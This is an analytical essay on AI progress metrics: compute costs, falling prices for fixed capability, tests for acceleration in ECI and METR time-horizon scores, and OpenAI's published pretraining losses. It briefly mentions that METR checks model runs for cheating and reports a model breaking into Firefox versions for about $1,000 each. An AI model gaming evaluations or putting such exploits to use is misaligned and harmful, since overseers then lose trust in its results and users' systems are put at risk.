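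Epoch AI puts the price of an H800 at $30,000, excluding servers, networking and power. DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

A like-for-like comparison would have shown a smaller gap. At the same $2 an hour, the 31 million chip-hours of Meta's final run for Llama 3.1-405B would cost $62 million, or 11 times DeepSeek's figure. Savings of this size are large but normal in catch-up progress. The market reacted as if the cost of frontier research had fallen a hundredfold or more, but nothing in DeepSeek's report supported that.

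The same accounting gives a rough cost for Grok 4, a more recent run. At 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, training it would take about 350 million chip-hours, assuming each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 40% utilization. That is about $450 million at the amortised cost for New Carlisle, or $700 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If each year frontier training compute keeps growing about fivefold and performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, the hardware cost of the largest runs will rise about 3.4-fold a year.

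The newest firm figures cover each company's total spending on compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates the growth at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. These totals include both research and serving customers, so a popular product can raise them without any change in research. Epoch AI has separated out research compute for Anthropic, as it did for MiniMax and Z.ai, but for Anthropic it had to rely on press reports of the company's projections.

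### The price of a fixed level of capability

To track the price of a fixed capability, an analyst picks a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and measures how fast that price falls. Epoch AI did this in 2025 and found that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score (*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, 2025).

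A 900-fold fall in price can overstate how much more efficient models have become. Developers usually price their models per token, and recent reasoning models write many more tokens to answer the same question. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model uses five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves. Hardware also gets cheaper, and competition can force companies to accept lower profits.

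Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove these effects. They collected old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on each benchmark. This gave them the cost of running the whole test. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, they had 138 prices from 93 models. They then fitted this equation:

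log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes for models with the same score, and e<sup>−β₂</sup> is the factor by which that price falls each year. The main analysis uses only models on the price-performance frontier, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models only. Any cloud company can offer an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then multiplied the result by 0.7 to account for hardware costs falling 30% a year. What remains is the saving from better algorithms and data:

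| Step | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly fall in price, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Yearly fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| After removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Implied effect of competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Implied effect of hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |

The last three rows of each column multiply to give the first. The raw price of mathematical ability (AIME) fell more than twice as fast as that of scientific knowledge (GPQA Diamond), yet the technical part of the decline was almost identical. The estimates are too imprecise to make much of this similarity, since the 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME and from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond. For SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, there were too few models to do the decomposition or even to be sure that the price had fallen.

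The hardware adjustment matters less than one might expect. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI trend in which performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. That is a slightly smaller change than a 30% fall in cost, so adjusting for it would leave 3.5 for GPQA Diamond instead of 3.2. Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% would leave 3.1. Even the 91% improvement between 2024 and 2025 purchases would leave 2.4, and that correction is surely too large, because cloud companies were still running many older chips.

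The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only those on the frontier, the yearly fall in price on GPQA Diamond shrank from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold. After the hardware adjustment, that would mean efficiency got slightly worse. They argue that developers optimise many of the other models for different things, such as speed. This seems reasonable, but it means the 3-fold figure describes the best available deals, not the typical model.

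It also measures the compute needed to run a model, whereas the estimates from model data measure the compute needed to train one. The two rates are similar, and Tadepalli takes this as a reason to pool them in forecasts, with half the weight on the rate for running compute. But developers can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute in training, either by training a small model for longer than usual or by distilling a large one into it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Some of the 3-fold saving for users may therefore be offset by higher training costs for developers.

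The advantage of price as an early-warning indicator is that anyone can collect it every week. If prices on GPQA Diamond started falling twice as fast, the yearly factor of decline would rise from 5.3 to 28, far outside the current interval of 2.4 to 11.5. But that interval is so narrow only because it uses 19 months of data, and individual comparisons are almost worthless. On AIME, Gundlach and colleagues describe a ten-cent model matching a one-dollar model from about three months earlier, which would mean a 10,000-fold price drop per year if it were a trend.

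Like catch-up progress, price lags behind the frontier and is more useful for predicting when many people will have access to a capability. Epoch AI recently had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that it broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each. A regulator could repeat this test with every major open-weight release to track the price of a specific dangerous capability, which would be more informative than the price of answering science questions.

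### Why the best models keep getting more expensive to run

The cost of getting the record score on a benchmark is rising, even though the price of any fixed score is falling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on a benchmark has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. They explain that if the price of running models falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the record costs ten times more. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task in December 2024 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

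Longer tasks raise costs further, because an agent that works for days produces far more text than a model that answers one question. A price index based on exam questions leaves out most of this spending.

Higher spending can also make progress look faster than it is. On GPQA Diamond, the scores of models on the price-performance frontier rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. About half of the apparent progress was therefore associated with more expensive answers. The effect was much smaller for AIME, where the rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2. Controlling for cost made no difference among the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, but that sample is too small to be conclusive. When a new model breaks a record, observers should still check its cost per task and ideally compare it with older models at the same budget.

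Chip shortages could push up list prices even as models become cheaper to run. Epoch AI researchers estimated in mid-2026 that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold. If that gap persists, Epoch AI expects access to the best models to get more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. An observer who relied on prices alone would then see a slowdown just when people were finding AI most useful. Checking whether chip rental prices are also rising would help avoid that mistake.

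### If compute slows while capability speeds up

Growth in chip sales has already slowed from 6-fold to 2.5-fold a year. If capability sped up at the same time, the obvious conclusion would be that algorithms and data were improving faster. Suppose a leading developer's training compute had been growing fivefold a year and its efficiency sixfold, so that effective compute, the product of the two, grew 30-fold. Then growth in training compute drops to 2.5-fold, but capability improves one and a half times as fast as before. Effective compute would now have to grow by a factor of 30<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 164, each year. Efficiency would therefore have to grow about 66-fold a year, which is 2.3 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

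That conclusion holds only if the developer's own training compute slowed, which can't be inferred from world chip sales. OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while worldwide sales grew more slowly. A company can also reassign chips it already has to research. If its total capacity grows 2.5-fold and the share it uses for research rises from 50% to 70%, its research compute grows 3.5-fold.

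Companies need time to install chips, train a model and release it, so a capability gain this year may come from chips sold last year or earlier. The type of compute matters too. In reinforcement learning, models generate huge numbers of attempts at tasks, which is much the same work as running agents for customers. Capacity for that work has grown 4.6-fold in a year, so a slowdown measured in operations per second may barely affect this stage of training.

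Even a real rise in efficiency wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Developers might have hired more researchers, bought better data or found one unusually good method, and at a single company, growth in research compute could also explain the rise. It also wouldn't show that progress could continue if compute stopped growing, since scale-dependent innovations and experiments both rely on compute. A slowdown in chip sales might take a year or two to reduce efficiency gains, and until then progress would look less dependent on compute than it was.

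## Testing whether capability scores have sped up

Public capability scores began rising faster around 2024, and the latest ones could be the start of another speedup. One way to test this is to fit several curves to the older scores and check which one best predicts the newer ones. This is better than judging from charts alone, because frontier models come out at irregular intervals and every score has some error.

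### Why a good fit isn't enough

A straight line represents steady progress. A line with a break represents a sudden switch to a new steady rate, and a steepening curve represents progress that keeps speeding up. Both have more adjustable parameters than a straight line, so they fit past scores at least as well even when the rate of progress hasn't changed.

Suppose six frontier models, released half a year apart, score 100, 105, 109, 116, 119 and 129. The last jump looks like an acceleration. The table compares three fits to these invented scores by root mean square error, a measure of the typical gap between a fit and the scores.

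| Curve | Error on the six known scores | Prediction for the next two models | Error if they score 131 and 136 | Error if they score 138 and 148 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 1.4 | 132 and 138 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Line with a break at the fifth model | 0.7 | 138 and 148 | 9.8 | 0.3 |
| Steepening curve (quadratic) | 1.1 | 136 and 144 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

The line with a break fits the six known scores best, but only the next two models' scores can show whether the break is real. If they are 131 and 136, the sixth model was an outlier and the line with a break gives the worst forecast of the three. Researchers with a long enough series can fit the curves to the early part and test them on the later part instead of waiting for new models.

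### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this method to four series:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time gives a straight line
- a mathematics index that combines several benchmarks with the same kind of equation as the ECI
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools

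The researchers fitted eight curves to each series. In the equations below, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the fitting program sets the other values.

| Curve | Equation | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | a + bt | The rate stays the same |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
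| Line with an optional break | One line, or two joined lines if they fit enough better | The rate may change on one date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct<sup>2</sup> | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)<sup>p</sup>, with p above 1 | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be<sup>ct</sup> | The rate rises by a fixed percentage each year |
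| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

For the ECI, the first round used only scores up to June 2024 to predict the later ones. The researchers then added one more observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until they ran out of data. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the six months after each cutoff.

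More frequent releases can make progress look faster, so the researchers also ran the test with daily values interpolated between record-setting models, and again with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held in every version. To check whether a curve ranked first because of a single model, the researchers repeated each ranking with one observation left out at a time. They counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these repeats.

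The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split predicted all three best. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves also predicted them well, so the study can't establish a precise growth rate or rule out that progress is still speeding up.

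Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on working under WeirdML's conditions, which allow few attempts and no tools. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

The study makes a convincing case that something changed, but its three positive results are not fully independent. Todd notes that mathematics drives much of the ECI's progress at the top end, so the ECI and the mathematics index partly measure the same thing. The time horizon mostly covers programming, which, like mathematics, is ideal for reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Although the fitting program did not use later scores, the researchers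 already knew that reasoning models had turned out to matter.

The cause of the speedup is less certain than the speedup. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer around when models began to reason at length. According to Todd, Epoch AI dates the faster ECI trend to early 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September. Either the estimated date is off by a few months, which is quite possible with so few models, or some of the speedup came from earlier changes in training.

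### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted a measure that worked for both very weak and very strong models. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the researchers behind the method, describes tasks from across that range. Choosing which of several files probably contains a password takes a person a few seconds, and GPT-2 could do it in 2019. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled internal word representations takes an engineer about eight hours.

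METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

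chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish much faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

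Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in them moves the horizon a lot. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Todd puts its 80% horizon at about one hour. These estimates imply a β of about 0.56, so the model should complete 37% of 30-hour tasks. If its success rate were five percentage points higher at every length, its 50% horizon would rise from 12 hours to about 17.

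### From a seven-month to a 3.6-month doubling time

In its original paper, from March 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated separate figures for 2024 and the first part of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's newest update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the update's doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

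| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× | METR |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× | Greenblatt |
| As of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× | Kinniment and colleagues |

Progress on this measure has almost doubled in speed, with the doubling time falling from seven months to 3.6. Faisal describes the newest models as continuing an existing exponential trend, so the update supports a lasting speedup since around 2024 but not a further one in 2026.

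In January, METR (2026) also introduced a larger set of tasks, but it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The models it left out included GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, so the new tasks alone are unlikely to explain the faster trend. However, the rates in the table come from different sets of tasks, so the exact ratio between them is uncertain.

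The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same.

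An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gives its harder tasks to stronger people. If it does, long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and the true horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

### Why week-long tasks are hard to measure

Most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report, and the longest took about 30 hours, according to Todd. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Opus 4.6 had already come close to that limit. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12, or about 13 months of progress at the current doubling time.

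A range that wide can hide either an acceleration or a slowdown. From 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would grow in seven months to 46 hours at the 3.6-month doubling time, or to 24 hours at the original seven-month one. Both figures fall within the uncertainty of the starting estimate, so establishing the faster rate requires results from many models.

The November update adds tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than the earlier ones. With these, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reach a horizon of about one working week, according to Faisal. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Getting three experts to attempt a 40-hour task would take 120 hours of paid work, and some of the experts might fail. METR also has to check that its instructions are clear, the task is possible and the model hasn't cheated, and these checks get harder as tasks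 get longer.

When models complete nearly every task in a set, their estimated ability depends on the few they still fail, so removing one faulty task can noticeably shift the estimate. Harder tasks solve this problem only if older models can complete some of them too. If they can't, the new tasks measure differences between current models but provide little evidence of whether progress has sped up.

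### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026

The ECI suffers less from this problem because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's September 2026 update reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, well above the previous best of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that record within days.

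GPT-5, released in August 2025, defines the 150 mark. At the old trend of 14 points a year, the score 15 months later would be 167.5. GPT-6 Astra was close to that trend. Fable 5.2 was 6.5 points above it, which put it between five and six months ahead.

The size of the apparent speedup depends on the starting point. Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points more than Fable 5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. That is a rate of 28 points a year, double the old rate. Measuring from GPT-5 instead gives 19 points a year. The uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone means the five-month rate could be anywhere from 19 to 36 points a year.

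A few strong releases can therefore look like a break in the trend. Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead on Anthropic's internal index but was roughly on trend on the public one, where outside estimates put it at about 161, according to Todd. Fable 5.2 is stronger evidence of a speed-up, since Epoch AI measured it directly and a second company soon released a model that matched it. But both companies may have just finished unusually large training runs, and the two models were scored on many of the same benchmarks.

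Applying the method Epoch AI used for past scores to those from the following months can settle the question. If scores return to the old trend line, the best score by May 2027 should be about 175, barely above Fable 5.2's. If the jump was permanent but the old rate resumed, it should reach 181. If the rate has doubled, it should be close to 188. Telling these cases apart will probably take several releases from different companies.

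### What a unit of progress means

All of these tests treat equal distances on the scale as equal amounts of progress, which is a modelling choice. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 12 hours. In hours, that step was bigger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight between one minute and five hours. The long-run trend looks steady because METR counts doublings, but each doubling doesn't necessarily require the same improvement in ability.

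Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

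This could produce a false trend break, because models would get through the easy stretch quickly without improving any faster, but it probably doesn't explain the whole speedup. Rein's estimates, worked backwards from the original trend, put models at a 30-minute horizon in about spring 2024. Reaching a 40-hour working week by September 2026 would take 6.3 doublings in 29 months, or about 4.6 months each. All of those doublings would come after the easy stretch, and they would still be faster than the original pace of one every seven months.

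The ECI similarly assumes that scores on every benchmark rise with ability along the same S-shaped curve, with only its position and steepness varying between benchmarks. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. This can easily make steady progress look like a gentle acceleration, or the reverse, which is another reason not to rely on a hyperbolic or exponential fit.

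A sudden break depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual bend does. Suppose the rate jumps from 15 to 30 points a year on one scale. Converting to another scale with no kink at that level multiplies the rates just before and just after the jump by the same factor, so the new rate is still twice the old one. Observers should therefore give more weight to sharp breaks that appear in several series at about the same level of confidence than to a line that slowly bends upwards.

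### Tasks with answers that computers can check

Capability tests mostly use self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's opinions. METR warns that its horizons describe what a newcomer or freelance contractor, not an experienced employee, could do in the given time. It also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

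In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think this gap affects how far AI can transform research and other work. If they are right, a speedup in capability scores could overstate the speedup in useful work.

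There is good evidence for a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update included a task to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

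Company data suggest that the gap is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares results on real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from the ECI and METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, as Faisal reports. The extrapolated horizons were around nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer.

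Some of that difference may come from tasks that nobody could complete. If 10% of real tasks are impossible, a model must complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, that would make the 80% horizon about 3.5 times shorter. If 20% are impossible, a model would have to complete all the others just to reach 80%. A few impossible tasks can't explain a 33-fold gap by themselves, but they make 80% horizons from the two settings hard to compare.

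It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, but four months is a short period. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different horizons, so some kinds of work may lag behind without improving more slowly. Models are also still getting better at open-ended tasks. A year before the November update, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

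Both kinds of task matter for an early warning about AI research. Writing and debugging code is easy to verify, so a speedup there could help researchers even if models remain poor at choosing what to study. A speedup in open-ended work would be more significant, but the tests for it are too new and too few to establish a rate. METR could start measuring that rate by giving each new model the same open-ended tasks and having the same people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

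## Reading pretraining loss

Pretraining loss shows the most dramatic sign of a speed-up in 2026. OpenAI's new base models have improved several times faster on this measure since early 2026 than in the three years before, although the ECI shows no matching acceleration. Loss is attractive as an indicator because it has no maximum score and a developer can calculate it before reinforcement learning starts. But it covers only the first stage of training, and these figures come from one company's tests on its own code.

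### How the loss is calculated

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If a model gives the right token a 50% chance in one place and a 10% chance in another, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.50.

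Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. This difference compounds over a passage. For a typical 100-token stretch, the model with the lower loss is e<sup>23</sup>, or about 10 billion, times more likely to produce exactly the right text.

Loss depends on training compute roughly as follows:

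L = E + A·C<sup>−α</sup>

This simplifies the scaling law that Ho and colleagues used by replacing model size and data with training compute, C. E is again the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and A and α are constants. C can instead stand for effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms and data.

In the invented example below, E is 0.5, A is 0.5 and α is 0.1. Compute grows fivefold every year.

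| Year | Compute | Loss | Fall since the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 0.926 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.862 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.809 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.763 | 0.046 |

Each year's growth in compute removes 15% of the remaining loss above E, so the yearly falls get smaller even when compute grows steadily. To repeat the first year's fall of 0.074 in the second year, the developer would need 6.8 times as much compute instead of five times. Steady progress is a straight line on the ECI, but a straight line on a chart of loss means that effective compute is growing by a larger factor each year. A loss line that gets steeper is therefore a strong signal of faster progress.

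### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that was held out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explains why the company published them. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. On this view, the loss tracks the main source of progress, and developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the losses helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

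The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply.

| Model | Release | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
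| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| Model behind major results in mathematics | 2026 | 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. The loss forecast is hard to assess because nobody knows how to work out which abilities appear at which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted the losses at which existing capabilities would appear.

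### METR's break in February 2026

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two joined straight lines and estimated from the data where they met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model. Including it could have exaggerated the recent pace, since the chart plots the other models by release date.

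The slow rate before the break depends a lot on GPT-3.5. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08. If the series starts with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the fitted line drops by only about 0.07 in the whole period up to February 2026. So the first step accounts for more than the entire fall on the line, and the models after GPT-4 barely improved. Comparing pairs of models shows how much the choice of baseline matters:

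| Baseline | Fall in loss per year | 2026 rate relative to baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 0.004 | about 40× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.017 | 9× |
| Fitted line, all models before the break | 0.022 | 7× |
| GPT-3.5 to o3 | 0.037 | 4× |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 | 0.051 | 3× |

Comparing pairs of models is a crude way to measure a trend, and METR's own range is narrower. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The speed-up appears in every fit. Leaving out GPT-3.5 makes the speed-up larger, because the earlier trend line becomes flatter.

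GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so measured by release dates, loss was falling faster then than in 2026. Release dates exaggerate that early pace, because two models can come out close together even if they were trained much further apart. Still, the series looks more like a stall between two periods of fast progress than a slow trend that suddenly broke, so 2022–2025 doesn't show the normal pace of pretraining.

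The scaling law points the same way. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, loss falls at this rate:

yearly rate of fall = α(L − E) ln g

α, L and E are the same just before and just after the break, so a rate 7.1 times as high requires ln g to be 7.1 times as large. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing fivefold a year, it would now have to grow 5<sup>7.1</sup>-fold, or about 92,000-fold, a year, which is absurd. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 18-fold, which is believable. The ratio is therefore easiest to explain if OpenAI's base models had been improving unusually slowly before the break.

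Some of the apparent stall could come from how loss is measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token is longer on average and harder to predict, so GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 with the new tokenizer. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then be 0.05 instead of 0.006, and the break in 2026 would look smaller. But this tokenizer change couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

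OpenAI also admits that the set of held-out code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Another objection is that newer models train on more code, so they would improve on a code test even if their general ability didn't change. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated open-weight models' losses separately on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the losses correlated strongly, which gives some reason to discount this objection.

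### Two years of research arriving at once

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less alarming explanation than a general acceleration in research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated improvements together. During those two years, its researchers kept finding better methods and the company kept adding chips, but neither showed up in the loss of a released model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. By gw's estimate, five or six months then passed before the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping increases in scale.

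OpenAI's publicity fits this account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as combining "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas. This is weak evidence, though, because companies say such things about most flagship models. In December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI vice president said that GPT-5.2 included improvements in pretraining, yet its loss was close to GPT-4's. Both can be true, because a developer can use better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller or cheaper model. A chart of loss by date doesn't show that kind of progress.

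The size of the fall doesn't rule out a backlog. On the invented curve used earlier, going from a loss of 0.90 to 0.76 takes 74 times as much effective compute. Two postponed years of fivefold annual growth in training compute would supply a factor of 25, leaving a factor of 3 for better methods. If E is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the total rises to about 540, leaving a factor of 21 for better methods. Over two years, that is 4.6-fold a year, well within ordinary estimates of algorithmic progress.

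Anthropic's data favour the view that a backlog at OpenAI explains part of the faster fall in loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports METR's assessment that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would produce this difference, but it wouldn't explain a speed-up at Anthropic, if there was one. The two companies use different test sets, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

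gw calls the backlog the null hypothesis to beat, and that seems right given how slow OpenAI's earlier progress was. It also doesn't exclude a role for AI, which may have helped researchers fix the pretraining problems or test the accumulated ideas sooner.

OpenAI could largely settle what caused the break with data it probably has. Each model's training compute would be the easiest to publish. Raschka asks for the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the earlier models' curve, extra compute explains the break. If they lie well below it, better methods or data must have contributed.

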